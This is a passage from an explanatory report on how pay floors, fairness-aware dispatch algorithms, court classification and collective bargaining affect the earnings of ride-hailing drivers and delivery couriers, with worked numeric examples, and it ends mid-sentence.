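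In *App-Based Worker Research*, the Seattle Office of Labor Standards objects that studies like An and colleagues' rely on small samples that overrepresent busy couriers. This limits how far the results apply to people who deliver occasionally. An and colleagues found small gains for less active couriers, but these were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The sampling problem doesn't explain the main result, however, because the comparison group used the same tracking app. The office's other objection, that six months may be too short to show the lasting effect, is stronger.

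DoorDash told GeekWire that its Seattle couriers earned over 20 percent less per hour on the app in 2024 than in 2023, and that the decline had reached nearly 25 percent by the third quarter of 2025. These figures are worse than An and colleagues' estimate, but they cover only one company. Average pay per hour online, after costs and before tips, ranged from $12.09 at one company to $25.37 at another, mostly because of differences in waiting time. The highest-paying company schedules its jobs in advance.

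### How new workers compete the gains away

An and colleagues attribute the Seattle result to the arrival of new couriers. Within three months of the law taking effect, couriers who had started after that date were making most of the city's deliveries. Elsewhere in the state, established couriers still made twice as many deliveries as newcomers.

Hourly earnings depend on how many people share the work:

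hourly earnings = pay per job × number of jobs ÷ total hours logged in

Suppose a 1 percent increase in pay per job reduces the number of jobs by η percent, because customers pay more, and a 1 percent increase in hourly earnings attracts σ percent more hours. For small changes,

change in hourly earnings = change in pay per job × (1 − η) ÷ (1 + σ)

If pay per job rises by 10 percent and η is 0.5, the number of jobs falls by 5 percent, so total pay rises by about 5 percent.

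| How many more hours workers offer | Change in hours | Change in hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| None (σ = 0) | 0% | +5% |
| Somewhat more (σ = 4) | +4% | +1% |
| As many as it takes (no limit on σ) | +5% | 0% |

In the last row, people keep joining until hourly earnings are no higher than before. Customers pay more, but the extra money goes to cover the additional hours workers spend waiting. If η is 1 or higher, total pay doesn't rise, so hourly earnings can't rise even if nobody joins.

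A voluntary raise can have the same result. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle studied cases in which Uber itself raised pay per trip. According to An and colleagues' summary of the study, more drivers joined, drivers waited longer for trips, and hourly earnings returned to where they started.

This helps explain why New York's couriers fared better than Seattle's. New York's minimum made apps pay for waiting time, so they limited who could work, and the couriers who got shifts kept the raise. In Seattle, access stayed open, and couriers spent more time waiting, which offset the raise. An and colleagues conclude that raising pay requires barriers to entry, which undermine the flexibility that many workers value. A city can also impose such a barrier itself. New York limits licenses for ride-hailing vehicles, and the number in good standing in February 2026 was 14 percent lower than the number licensed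 in August 2019.

### When a guarantee makes the market unstable

With a fixed minimum per trip, new drivers eventually stop joining because longer waits reduce hourly earnings. A minimum that rises automatically as utilization falls removes this limit. Suppose the formula guarantees $18 an hour and many people would happily drive for $15. They join, utilization falls, and the minimum per trip rises to maintain $18 an hour. The company raises fares to cover it, customers take fewer trips, and utilization falls again. Drivers still earn $18 an hour, so more people join.

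The cycle continues until the company limits access or runs out of customers. If the guarantee were $15, nobody else would have a reason to join, but it wouldn't raise anyone's pay either. A guarantee high enough to raise pay therefore needs a limit on entry to keep the market stable. Lockouts are one limit, though a harsh one for people who have already paid for a car. The fixed rates New York adopted in 2025 make the market more stable but no longer guarantee the target.

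*Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (2025) simulated a driver minimum wage with and without lockouts. The minimum substantially affected drivers' incomes, but it could also raise fares and threaten platforms' survival. With lockouts, platforms made much more profit and the remaining drivers earned more, but many others lost their work and customers got worse service. These results come from a model, but in New York, the couriers whom the apps let in have also had higher hourly earnings.

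### Who is entitled to a minimum wage

New York and Seattle wrote their minimum pay rules for independent contractors, whom ordinary minimum wage laws don't cover. Elsewhere, a driver's right to minimum pay usually depends on how a court classifies the driver.

In February 2021, the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Uber BV v Aslam* that the Uber drivers in the case were "workers", a British category between employee and self-employed that carries a right to the minimum wage and paid holidays. The court accepted that they were working whenever they were logged in within their licensed area and ready to take trips. Uber then promised a minimum wage, but only for the time between accepting a trip and completing it. At the 53 percent utilization in the British audit, a floor of £12 per engaged hour guarantees only £6.36 per hour logged in. Drivers in the audit averaged well above that before costs,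 so the difference between the two definitions of working time matters most on days when earnings are low.

Dutch judges have been more willing to see drivers as entrepreneurs. A lower court had found that Uber's drivers were employees, which would have brought them under the taxi industry's collective agreement. On January 27, 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that the drivers in the case before it were not employees. Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026) lists the court's reasons, including that drivers invested in their own cars, chose their hours, could refuse trips and bore financial risks. Many also worked for several platforms.

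The court added that other Uber drivers might still be employees if their circumstances differed. Noor, the Amsterdam driver with the €7 offer, might therefore have to prove that she herself is an employee before she could claim the agreed taxi wage. Convention 193 wouldn't help her much if she failed, since it requires a minimum wage only for employees.

Pay floors can also affect how courts classify workers. Platforms argue that drivers are self-employed because they are free to choose when to log in and which trips to decline. An hourly minimum gives platforms a reason to schedule shifts, cap log-ins and remove people who refuse too much work. A platform that does all of this will find it harder to persuade a court that its workers run their own businesses.

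## Adding worker welfare to the matching objective

Pay floors leave a platform's objective unchanged. Since about 2019, researchers have tried changing the dispatch software instead, either by adding workers' income to its objective or by adding a constraint that protects that income. They then run the changed software on past taxi or delivery records to see who gains and what is lost.

### A weight on the lower worker's earnings

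The most direct method adds two aims together:

maximize efficiency + λ × worker welfare

Efficiency can mean revenue, trips served or short pickups. The weight λ (lambda) is the amount of efficiency the platform will give up for one more unit of worker welfare. If λ is zero, the algorithm gives worker welfare no weight, as in ordinary dispatch.

Total pay can't be the measure of welfare if each job's pay is fixed, because workers A and B receive £21 between them however dispatch pairs them with the two orders. The welfare term has to reflect how the money is divided. Suppose each minute of pickup costs the platform c, and each pound of the lower worker's earnings has weight λ. Dispatch then maximizes

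λ × lower worker's earnings − c × minutes of pickup

The faster pairing took 6 minutes and left B with £46, so it scores 46λ − 6c. The slower one took 9 minutes and left B with £55, so it scores 55λ − 9c. The slower pairing scores higher when 9λ > 3c, or λ > c/3. If a minute of pickup costs 60p, dispatch switches to the slower pairing once the platform values a pound for B at more than 20p of its own money.

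B's extra £9 comes from A.

### The shadow price of a constraint

A platform can instead require that no worker earns less than a set amount each day. This rule doesn't require choosing a weight for worker welfare, but it still limits how well the platform can do on its objective. The constraint's shadow price is how much the objective would improve if the minimum were one unit lower.

If the minimum is £45, the faster pairing already satisfies it, so the shadow price is zero. A minimum of £50 forces dispatch to use the slower pairing. With only two orders, this adds the full three minutes. Over many similar batches, the platform could use the slower pairing only some of the time. Using it in a third of batches would give the lower-earning worker an average of £49 and take an average of 7 minutes. Each additional pound then adds a third of a minute, so the shadow price is c/3.

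Dispatch switched pairings at this same weight. A company that adopts a guarantee has therefore set an exchange rate between workers' pay and customers' time, even if nobody there has calculated it.

No pairing can satisfy a minimum above £55, so the designers have to decide what happens in that case. One option is for the platform to make up the difference in cash. But when a different pairing would also meet the minimum, the platform may prefer to switch pairings. Raising B from £46 to £50 in cash costs £4, while the slower pairing costs £1.80 at 60p a minute. The platform would therefore rearrange the jobs, and A would pay for B's guarantee by earning less.

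### Raising the lowest income

The philosopher John Rawls argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the people who are worst off. Applied to dispatch, this gives

maximize the smallest value of (hⱼ + wⱼ) over all workers j

where hⱼ is what worker j has earned so far and wⱼ is what the next job adds. Lesmana, Zhang and Bei (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in On-Demand Ridesourcing*, let the platform choose how far to pursue this. It sets a target s, the fraction of the highest achievable minimum that it wants to reach. They prove that some assignment always meets the target while keeping at least 2/(2 + s) of the best possible efficiency, after a deduction for longer pickups. Reaching half of the highest minimum therefore costs at most a fifth of efficiency, and reaching all of it costs at most a third, plus the deduction. No algorithm can promise more.

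The losses were much smaller in tests on New York taxi trips from May 2013. In one batch that the researchers made deliberately difficult, the lowest total earned by any driver rose more than sixfold, while efficiency fell by less than 6 percent. The efficiency figure includes what drivers had earned before the batch, so the loss on the new trips alone was somewhat larger. In a two-hour simulation of 2,000 vehicles, the efficiency loss was negligible.

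However, the conditions in the two-hour test were favorable to drivers. Lesmana and colleagues started the vehicles in places with plenty of requests and removed up to 4 percent of trips because they ended too far from other customers. A real platform has to assign a driver to such trips, and they are among the main reasons that drivers' incomes differ.

Customers can also cause inequality. Xu and Xu (2020), in *Trading the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare*, consider customers who cancel after seeing the name or photo of a driver from a group they dislike. A platform that dispatches drivers to avoid cancellations will give that group less work. Xu and Xu measure fairness by the worst-off group's matches as a share of the jobs it could take. Their two algorithms follow a plan built for profit in a share α of decisions and one built for fairness in a share β.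 The better algorithm guarantees about 0.46α of the best possible profit and 0.46β of the best possible fairness, so an even split guarantees about 23 percent of each.

Xu and Xu also prove that the profit and fairness guarantees, measured against their benchmarks, can never add up to more than 100 percent. In the worst case, a platform that guarantees more fairness has to guarantee less profit. The tradeoff was less severe in a simulation of one afternoon hour in New York, where changing the balance affected profit relatively little and fairness a lot. But taxi records don't include race, so Xu and Xu had to invent the drivers' race and the cancellation rates. The simulation therefore shows how their method behaves, but it can't measure what discrimination costs real drivers.

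*Towards Fairness in Online Service with k Servers* (2023) applies Rawls's idea to food delivery and proves that the problem is strongly NP-hard, so a platform would need an approximate method.

A more basic flaw in raising the lowest total is that it ignores hours worked. A driver who logged in ten minutes ago will usually have the lowest earnings in the city, so dispatch would favor that driver over one who has earned £40 in eight hours.

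### Equalizing hourly income over weeks

Sühr, Biega and colleagues (2019), in *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*, take hours into account by aiming for

Uᵢ ÷ Tᵢ = Uⱼ ÷ Tⱼ for every pair of drivers i and j

where U is a driver's income and T is time logged in, both added up over weeks. The long period gives dispatch more freedom. A driver who does badly on Monday can catch up on Thursday, so the software doesn't have to send someone across the city on Monday to keep incomes equal.

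They tested this on a month of records from a taxi app in a large Asian city, with 1,462 drivers and 231,268 jobs. The company had sent the nearest free taxi to each customer, and the lower-earning half of drivers had received 28 percent of the income. The table compares four alternatives with the nearest-taxi rule. Income is the distance driven with customers minus the distance to pickups.

| Rule | Drivers' total income | Distance to pickups | Inequality of hourly income |
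|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with lowest hourly income chooses first | −42% | +194% | −97% |
| Equalize hourly income, with equal weight on customers | +1% | −4% | −1% |
| Equalize hourly income, with no weight on customers | −3% | +13% | +444% |
| Equalize total income, with no weight on customers | +0.3% | −1% | −7% |

Letting the worst-off driver choose first made hourly incomes nearly equal, but drivers spent so much time driving to distant customers that they lost two-fifths of their total income. The balanced rule cost nothing but changed very little. Sühr and colleagues also warn that customers gained under some rules because drivers in the data happened to end up closer to later customers.

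The third rule was a failure of direct alignment, because it was supposed to equalize hourly income but made inequality more than five times as large. The software compared every driver with the highest hourly income anyone had reached, including drivers who had since logged off. One lucky driver with a short shift could set a target that nobody else would meet. The software then favored newcomers, because a job raises their average fastest. A £10 job adds £2 an hour to the average of someone who has worked 5 hours, but only 20p for someone who has worked 50. Drivers with long hours ended up with almost nothing. The researchers suggest comparing drivers only with others who are currently free.

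Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2022), in *FairFoody*, bring hourly fairness to food delivery. They used six days of orders from a platform in three large Indian cities, and simulated a standard algorithm that minimizes delivery times. Couriers' incomes were very unequal even after accounting for hours. The main cause was where they worked. Their alternative calculates each courier's income as

income per hour = (w₁ × driving time + w₂ × time waiting at restaurants) ÷ time logged in

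where w₁ and w₂ are rates of pay. It then minimizes the gap between the highest and lowest hourly incomes. A constraint protects customers, because the chosen courier can't be more than a set number of times farther from the restaurant than the nearest one.

The new algorithm made incomes up to ten times more equal, with little effect on delivery times. Food delivery suits this approach because restaurants in the data took 8 to 10 minutes on average to prepare an order. A courier who is 8 minutes away may arrive just as the food is ready. In ride-hailing, a customer matched with a more distant driver would wait longer.

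### A guaranteed minimum

In a later study, *Gigs with Guarantees*, the same group (Nair, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) found that this equality had a drawback. They propose Work4Food, a system that guarantees each courier a minimum income for the time they are logged in. The results below compare Work4Food with FairFoody and FoodMatch, the standard algorithm, in one city. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone earns the same per hour and approaches 1 as one person takes everything.

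| | FoodMatch | FairFoody | Work4Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delivery time | 15.9 min | 16.1 min | 16.7 min |
| Gini coefficient of hourly income | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Average engaged time per courier | 2.31 hours | 3.26 hours | 2.19 hours |
| Platform's payments to couriers (FoodMatch = 100) | 100 | 141 | 106 |

FairFoody sends couriers from farther away, so they did 41 percent more work to deliver the same orders. In the simulation, the platform pays them for every engaged hour and so bears the cost of the extra work. But Nair and colleagues note that couriers typically receive a fee per order. If a platform used FairFoody and kept paying per order, couriers would receive the same total pay for 41 percent more work. Their average pay per engaged hour would fall by 29 percent, though incomes would still be far more equal.

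Work4Food promises each courier a share g of engaged time for every hour logged in. If a courier gets less work than that, the platform pays for the missing time as well:

platform's cost = p × (hours worked + promised hours not provided)

The platform sets p, the pay per engaged hour, so that p × g equals the minimum wage. Suppose the minimum is £12, couriers log in for 1,000 hours in total, and there are 600 hours of work.

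| Promised share of work (g) | Pay per engaged hour | Pay for work | Top-ups | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £24 | £14,400 | £0 | £14,400 |
| 60% | £20 | £12,000 | £0 | £12,000 |
| 80% | £15 | £9,000 | £3,000 | £12,000 |

The cheapest promise is 60 percent, which equals the utilization rate. Promising more doesn't raise the total, but some couriers may then earn their money through work while others receive it as top-ups. Nair and colleagues prefer the 60 percent promise because it divides the work more evenly.

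The guarantee also changes which courier gets an order. Giving work to a courier who is below their promised hours adds nothing to the platform's cost, because the platform would owe them the money anyway. The platform therefore offers orders to these couriers first.

However, every hour a courier is logged in costs the platform at least £12, so it can save £2,400 by keeping 200 idle hours off the app. One version of Work4Food does this by predicting how much work a courier will find and turning them away if it can't meet the guarantee. Another lets everyone in but adjusts the guarantee to the predicted work, so a courier in a quiet area is guaranteed less. New York's couriers faced the same choice between open access and a reliable hourly income.

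### When a fairer objective doesn't help the lowest earners

In their study of shared rides, Raman, Shah and Dickerson (2021), in *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling*, found that no objective they tested raised the pay of the lowest earners above what they got from the standard objective, which maximizes the number of requests served. One of those objectives was designed to make drivers' incomes more equal:

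maximize Σπᵢ − λ × Var(π)

Here πᵢ is driver i's income, and the variance Var(π) measures how widely incomes are spread. The researchers simulated up to 200 vehicles carrying New York taxi passengers. With 200 vehicles, this objective narrowed the spread but lowered incomes for all drivers.

This can happen with workers A and B. We can compare the slower pairing with a third option, in which B takes the £15 order and nobody takes the £6 order.

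| | A's earnings | B's earnings | Total | Variance | Score if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes order 2, B takes order 1 | £96 | £55 | £151 | 420 | 109 |
| B takes order 1, order 2 goes unserved | £90 | £55 | £145 | 306 | 114 |

The software would leave a customer without a delivery to stop A from earning £6, even though B would gain nothing. An objective that raises the lowest income wouldn't reward this, because A's earnings don't affect it once A is ahead of B.

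Equalizing drivers' incomes worked better for customers when vehicles were scarcer. With 50 vehicles, drivers served more requests under this objective than under the standard one, both overall and in the worst-served neighborhood. Raman and colleagues think this is because drivers took more short, cheap rides.

The finding about the lowest earners is a strong reason to doubt that a fairness term will raise pay, but it may not apply to every market. Even 200 vehicles could serve only a small share of the requests, so drivers probably spent little time idle. Low earners could gain from better jobs, but hardly from more of them. In the Asian taxi data, by contrast, drivers had a customer only about a fifth of the time.

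Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh (2023), in *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems*, obtained a more encouraging result against the same standard method. They keep the existing score for each match and add a bonus for drivers with below-average income:

new score = old score + δ × (average income − driver's income) × value of the job

Kumar and colleagues scale incomes so that the highest is 1, which puts A at 1, B at 0.44 and the average at 0.72. In the original example, the bonus makes dispatch switch from the faster pairing, which scores 14, to the slower one, which scores 11, once δ exceeds 1.2. The formula can also penalize drivers who earn more than average, but the researchers found that using only bonuses usually gave a better balance between fairness and service.

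Researchers simulated a day in Manhattan with 1,000 vehicles and used similar bonuses for customers from poorly served areas. For most of the algorithms they tested, they could make drivers' incomes more equal while still serving at least 95 percent as many requests as before. Out of 175 combinations of settings, 15 beat the standard method on all five measures, including the lowest driver's income. With that many combinations, a few could win by chance, but all 15 used small weights, which suggests a real pattern.

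The result is still weak evidence about pay. The simulation gave every request a value of 1, so "income" apparently meant the number of rides. It also assumed that every driver worked all 24 hours, which removes the difference between daily and hourly income.

Raman and colleagues also tested redistributing income after the jobs are done. Drivers keep a fraction r of their income and pay the rest into a pool, which goes mainly to those who earned less than they contributed. They measure contribution with the Shapley value, a concept from game theory that averages how much a driver adds to total income across every possible group of other drivers.

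For example, suppose drivers 1 and 2 can each serve a $10 customer, and drivers 2 and 3 can each serve a $5 customer. Only two of the three will get a job, but their Shapley values are $5.83 each for drivers 1 and 2 and $3.33 for driver 3. (The paper prints $5 for driver 1, but its figures give $5.83.) A driver who waited all day would therefore receive something for being available, from a pool funded entirely by other drivers. In the simulation with r = 0.9, drivers who doubled their contribution still received an average of 80 percent more, so the pool didn't remove the reward for working.

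### Equal incomes can still be low

Dividing the 231,268 jobs equally would not have made the Asian taxi drivers well paid. Each driver would have had about 158 jobs in the month. At 22 minutes per job, that is 58 hours with a customer out of roughly 260 hours logged in. Fair dispatch can prevent one driver from getting 20 jobs while another gets 300, but it doesn't change the average unless it also shortens pickups or serves more customers.

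It could even fall if more drivers joined, which these studies don't account for because they hold the number of drivers fixed. If dispatch guaranteed everyone an average hourly income, driving in a quiet suburb would become as attractive as driving downtown. More people would log in there and share the same work, as happened in Seattle after its pay floor began.

Most of the studies also treat the pay for each job as fixed. Under dynamic pay, a platform could assign better trips to its lowest earners and then offer them less for each trip, or narrow the income gap by cutting what its highest earners receive. Sühr and colleagues note that drivers might also refuse jobs that are too far away. If so, their simulation underestimates the harm to customers, as do the other simulations in which drivers accept every job.

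Workers can also take advantage of an income target. If dispatch gives priority to low earners, a driver can decline mediocre jobs in the morning, fall behind, and get the best ones in the afternoon. Someone who has earned £40 on one app and £70 on another counts as a low earner on the first. A target for hourly income has the same weakness as an hourly pay floor, since people can log in and decline every job.

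A company could more easily raise the lowest income among its active workers from £40 to £90 by logging B off before the two orders arrive, without paying anyone more. Anyone checking such a target would need data on the workers the company turned away.

### Including pay and the take rate

Fairer matching does not change the platform's share, because it only moves jobs between workers. In *Rawlsian Fairness in Online Bipartite Matching*, Esmaeili, Duppala and colleagues describe matching platforms as having three parties, the two sides being matched and the operator, and note that designers have traditionally focused on the operator's profit. Discussions of how to balance customers' and workers' interests can overlook that profit.

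*Dynamic Car Dispatching and Pricing* comes closest to including worker welfare. The model sets customers' prices and drivers' pay separately, and requires that pay at least cover drivers' costs. But it also requires all the money from customers to go to drivers, which fixes the take rate at zero, so the model can't be used to study how large that rate should be.

The following formulation is an invented illustration, not a proposal from any of these studies. The platform chooses who does each job, what the customer pays (P), what the worker receives (w), and any top-up to a worker's income (b):

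maximize Σ(Pᵢ − wᵢ − kᵢ) − Σbⱼ − c × M, subject to

- yⱼ + bⱼ ≥ m × Hⱼ for every worker j
- Σwᵢ + Σbⱼ ≥ (1 − τ) × ΣPᵢ
- wᵢ is at least the reservation pay of the worker who does job i

In the objective, k is the other costs of a job and M is total pickup minutes. The first constraint is a pay floor, where y is a worker's pay for the week after driving costs, H is the hours they were logged in, and m is the hourly minimum. The second constraint caps the weekly take rate at τ.

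To apply this to A and B, suppose customers pay £28 for the two orders, the workers would refuse less than £15 and £6, and each minute of pickup costs 60p. For simplicity, the floor is £50 for the day, ignoring driving costs, and any extra pay that the take-rate cap requires is split in proportion to the pay for each order.

| Rule | Pairing | A's earnings | B's earnings | Platform keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
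| Neither | Faster | £105 | £46 | £7 |
| Floor of £50 | Slower | £96 | £55 | £7 |
| Take rate of at most 15% | Faster | £107 | £46.80 | £4.20 |
| Both | Faster | £105 | £50 | £3 |

With only the floor, the platform chooses the slower pairing, and B's gain comes out of A's earnings. With only the cap, the workers get £2.80 more, but most of it goes to A. With both, the platform has to give up at least £2.80 anyway. The slower pairing would cost it another £1.80, or £4.60 in total, so paying B a £4 top-up becomes cheaper. B reaches the floor, A loses nothing, and the customers keep their faster pickups.

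The platform still has to cover insurance and other costs from the £3. If those come to £5, it loses money on these orders and would try to raise prices, which would mean fewer jobs. The floor would also attract new workers. A real version would therefore need estimates of how customers and workers respond, and a rule about who can log in when there isn't enough work.

### No known deployment

No ride-hailing, delivery or freight platform appears to have reported using a dispatch objective that raises the lowest income, equalizes hourly pay or guarantees a minimum. The closest examples are DiDi's and Lyft's value functions, which incidentally favor drivers in places with poor prospects, and Meituan's delivery score, which includes couriers' goals among others.

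Researchers are still developing methods. In *Fair and Efficient Ridesharing* (2024), Makhdomi and Gillani simulate directing low-earning drivers in Washington and New York to areas where they are likely to find customers. *HCRide* (2025) combines fairness to passengers with drivers' preferences. Lyu and colleagues use a language model to weigh the platform's revenue against income fairness, which takes more computing power than conventional dispatch. They also describe an earlier system for raising the income of the lowest-earning driver, which its designers tested on 13 million real orders.

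Replaying old orders can't show whether drivers would refuse more jobs or quit, or whether new drivers would join. Kumar and colleagues write that nobody should deploy their method without enough testing to make sure it doesn't harm drivers' livelihoods.

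## Who should choose the objective

Each fairness formula contains a weight or a minimum that someone has to set. At present the platform sets it, within any legal limits. The choice could instead go to a legislature, to the platform and a union together, to everyone affected through a vote, or to the workers themselves.

### The platform, if workers can leave

The argument for leaving the choice to the platform depends on three premises: the platform knows better than anyone how customers and workers respond to a change, workers who dislike the terms can leave, and losing them costs the platform enough that it will offer better terms to keep them.

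Many workers seem content. *Massachusetts Question 3 would authorize a union and collective bargaining*, published by the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, cites a 2021 Pew survey in which 78 percent of gig workers felt positive about their arrangements with platforms. A survey of current workers misses those who have already quit, but the figure is still evidence against the view that gig workers are generally miserable.

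Flexible hours are a large part of the appeal of platform work. In *The Value of Flexible Work*, Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2017) estimated what flexibility is worth by studying when Uber drivers chose to work and what they could expect to earn then. The lowest pay a driver will accept changes from hour to hour. Suppose every hour pays $20, and a driver would work for $10 in the morning, $35 when the children come home from school, and $14 in the evening. A driver who can choose hours works the morning and the evening and gains $16. A fixed shift covering all three hours pays $60 for time the driver values at $59, a gain of only $1.

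The study found that drivers gained more than twice as much as they would under less flexible arrangements. If they had to work inflexible hours at the same pay, they would cut their hours by more than two-thirds. Uber supplied the data through one of the authors, but Chen and colleagues write that the company could review the paper only to check that it didn't present confidential information in a misleading way.

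This is good evidence against forcing drivers into shifts, but much weaker evidence that the platform should set pay as it likes. If pay in the example fell to $17, the driver would still be $10 ahead and log in. The more drivers value flexibility, the further a platform can cut pay before they leave for a job with fixed hours. Only another app with the same flexibility can prevent such cuts.

Drivers can switch between apps, but not easily. According to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *Transportation network company drivers* (2025), a company in California that wants its drivers to count as contractors can stop them from using other apps only during engaged time. Many drivers keep two apps open. But offers arrive one at a time and expire within seconds, so a driver has to accept $12 from Uber without knowing whether Lyft would have offered $14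 a minute later. Drivers also can't take their ratings to another app, and splitting trips between apps makes it harder to collect the points that Uber rewards.

Switching platforms also helps drivers only if another platform is better, and in New York a lockout on one app encouraged the other to lock drivers out too. British drivers could use Uber's rivals throughout the audit period, and their hourly pay still fell. Competition probably keeps pay from falling to the least each driver would accept, but it gives platforms little reason to account for burdens they all ignore, such as unpaid waiting.

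### The legislature, through limits

A legislature answers to customers, workers and residents affected only by the traffic, so it can claim to speak for everyone the platform affects. It can also bind all the platforms at once, which matters because Uber would lose customers to Lyft if it alone raised pay and fares.

This argument assumes that lawmakers hear from all these people equally, which is a weak premise. In 2019, California passed a law presuming that workers are employees. Uber and Lyft then won an exemption through Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure that keeps app drivers as contractors with their own earnings guarantee. *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official* (Leathley, 2026) reports that ride-hailing companies spent more than $200 million promoting the measure. Voters approved it, so it would be too simple to say that the companies overrode the public, but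 drivers had far less money to make their own case.

Lawmakers are also badly placed to choose an objective function. They can require $5 per job, but they can't recalculate the value of a pickup minute whenever the market changes. They could hand that task to a standing body with seats for each side. California created such a council for fast food workers, but *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing* (Fong, 2026) reports that it has not met in over a year because the governor hasn't appointed a chair.

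Laws therefore work best as constraints. One such law raised the hourly income of New York's couriers, even though the apps found ways around parts of it.

### Bargaining between workers and platforms

Bargaining is based on the assumptions that workers know which terms matter most to them and that together they can impose a cost on the platform that no single driver could. But competition law can treat independent contractors who agree on prices as a cartel, so a state that wants them to bargain has to exempt them.

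Massachusetts voters gave drivers a way to bargain collectively in November 2024 by approving Question 3. Drivers remain contractors, but a union can represent all of them once it has signatures from 25 percent of active drivers, meaning those who complete more than the median number of trips. That is about one driver in eight. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bargaining, Impasse resolution procedures, and final determination by the Secretary of Labor* (2024) requires companies to bargain over wages, benefits and terms of work. The list includes the criteria for deactivation but is open-ended, so a union could argue that it covers dispatch. The state's labor secretary makes the final determination.

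The state certified the App Drivers Union in spring 2026, and talks began in August. By mid-November, the two sides had tentatively agreed on procedures for grievances and arbitration, but they disagreed about what should happen before a company deactivates a driver and had not yet discussed pay (Solis, 2026, *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks*). The union's principal officer told Solis that the app had shut out drivers who shared a name with someone else, and that some had failed a photo check after shaving. Lyft said it wanted drivers to have "meaningful recourse" but needed to act quickly on safety. *Massachusetts rideshare drivers rally for fair contract, higher wages* (Adame, 2026) reports that union leaders complain the companies lack urgency.

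California's law came out of a deal that also lowered the companies' insurance requirements. Under California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1340* (2025), a union needs the support of 30 percent of active drivers, which again means only the busier half. The California Gig Workers Union won certification on September 9, 2026, and plans to survey drivers about their priorities before it starts bargaining. Bloomberg Government's *Uber's California Union Deal Will Let Drivers Bargain* puts the number of drivers affected at around 800,000. Aere's *California Uber, Lyft drivers set to form union* (2026) reports that some drivers in San Diego don't want a union.

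The California law makes earnings a mandatory subject of bargaining. But its next section leaves each company with "exclusive control" over its pricing, software and algorithm, and no agreement may take that away. The table applies these provisions to invented contract terms.

| Contract term | Could the union win it? |
|---|---|
| At least $25 per hour logged in | Yes, if the companies agree, since it concerns earnings |
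| Offers must show what the customer pays | Yes, since the agreement has to address what drivers see in an offer |
| The company keeps at most 25 percent of fares | Unclear, because it concerns both earnings and pricing |
| Pay may not depend on a driver's past acceptances | Probably not, because it restricts the algorithm |
| Dispatch must favor drivers who have earned least | Probably not, for the same reason |

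California drivers can therefore bargain for constraints on the result, but the platform keeps the objective.

Even the constraints will be hard to win. Companies with at least 80 percent of the market must approve an agreement, and they must include the two largest, so Uber and Lyft can each block it. If talks fail, an arbitrator can step in, but the arbitrator's recommendations on pay above Proposition 22's minimum aren't binding. An agreement also can't limit drivers' freedom to choose when they work. That protects the flexibility Chen and colleagues measured, but it stops the union from accepting a cap on log-ins in return for higher hourly pay. Without a cap, a raise per trip could draw in new drivers, and longer waits between trips could cancel out the raise, as happened to Seattle's couriers.

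Rideshare Drivers United's *Recognition Under AB 1340 Is One Step* (2026), a statement from a rival drivers' group, also objects that a contract would have to roughly triple California drivers' pay just to reach the state's minimum wage. It estimates that they average less than $6 an hour after expenses and unpaid waiting. The estimate comes from campaigners, but even if the true figure is somewhat higher, drivers would start bargaining from below the minimum wage. The group points out that New York's drivers got their pay floor from regulation, without a right to bargain.

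Others think drivers should become employees first. The Teamsters' president said of Question 3 that "there is no 'third way,'" as quoted by OnLabor. British Columbia did this in 2023 by reclassifying platform workers, and about 1,000 Uber drivers in the city of Victoria won a contract in April 2026. Fong calls it the first of its kind in North America. The American campaigns cover far more people but have no contract yet, and they may wait a long time for one. Workers at an Amazon warehouse in New York voted to unionize in 2022 and still have no contract, according to Stocktonia.

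The agreements that Chinese platforms have signed with the official union federation cover algorithms, so the subject can be negotiated. They are weaker evidence of workers' own bargaining power, because the federation answers to the Communist Party and the government wanted these agreements. The ILO's new convention may encourage other such agreements. De Stefano reads its article on the responsible use of automated systems as requiring governments to promote bargaining over how those systems shape pay and other terms of work, whether or not the workers are employees. California's exclusive-control clause would fit poorly with that reading.

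Customers take no part in any of these talks. A union and the platforms could agree to raise pay by $2 a trip and add $2 to every fare, which would suit both as long as few customers left. California asserts in its law that the benefits of bargaining outweigh its anticompetitive effects, but nobody can check that until there is an agreement.

### When the platform can use driverless cars

A union's strength depends on what the platform loses if drivers refuse to work. Suppose a trip is worth $15 to the platform before it pays anyone, and the least drivers will accept is $8. If the two sides split the difference, the driver gets $11.50. Now suppose a driverless car can do the same trip for $12. The platform will never pay a driver more than $12, so splitting the difference gives $10. Drivers lose $1.50 a trip even if no driverless car takes one of their jobs.

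The effect is smaller where driverless cars can't operate, or on a Friday night when they are all busy. It could also grow gradually, as each new driverless car makes a strike a little less costly to the company. California's law would give the union little protection, because each company also keeps exclusive control of its "operations and areas of service".

Drivers may have more influence in politics. Labor leaders, including the App Drivers Union, opposed a provision that would have legalized driverless ride-hailing in Massachusetts, and the governor then dropped it. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) relays this from a Boston Globe report. No contract with Uber could have given the union this result. But customers who might have had cheaper rides lost out, and a transportation consultant told the Globe that policymakers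 can't judge the question well until they know the total effect on society.

Rideshare Drivers United also argues that driverless cars navigate using data that drivers produced over more than ten years without being paid for it. If so, drivers helped build their own competition, which would be a reason to compensate them regardless of their current bargaining power. The group doesn't show how much the cars depend on this data.

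### A vote among everyone affected

A structured vote could include customers as well as workers. Nobody can hold an election for every dispatch decision, so researchers have tried using people's preferences to cast votes on their behalf. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) developed the approach for dilemmas involving driverless cars. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, applied it with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that decides which of several hundred organizations receives each food donation.

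The participants were staff, food donors, recipient organizations, and the volunteers who drive the food, about two dozen people in all. The system worked in these steps:

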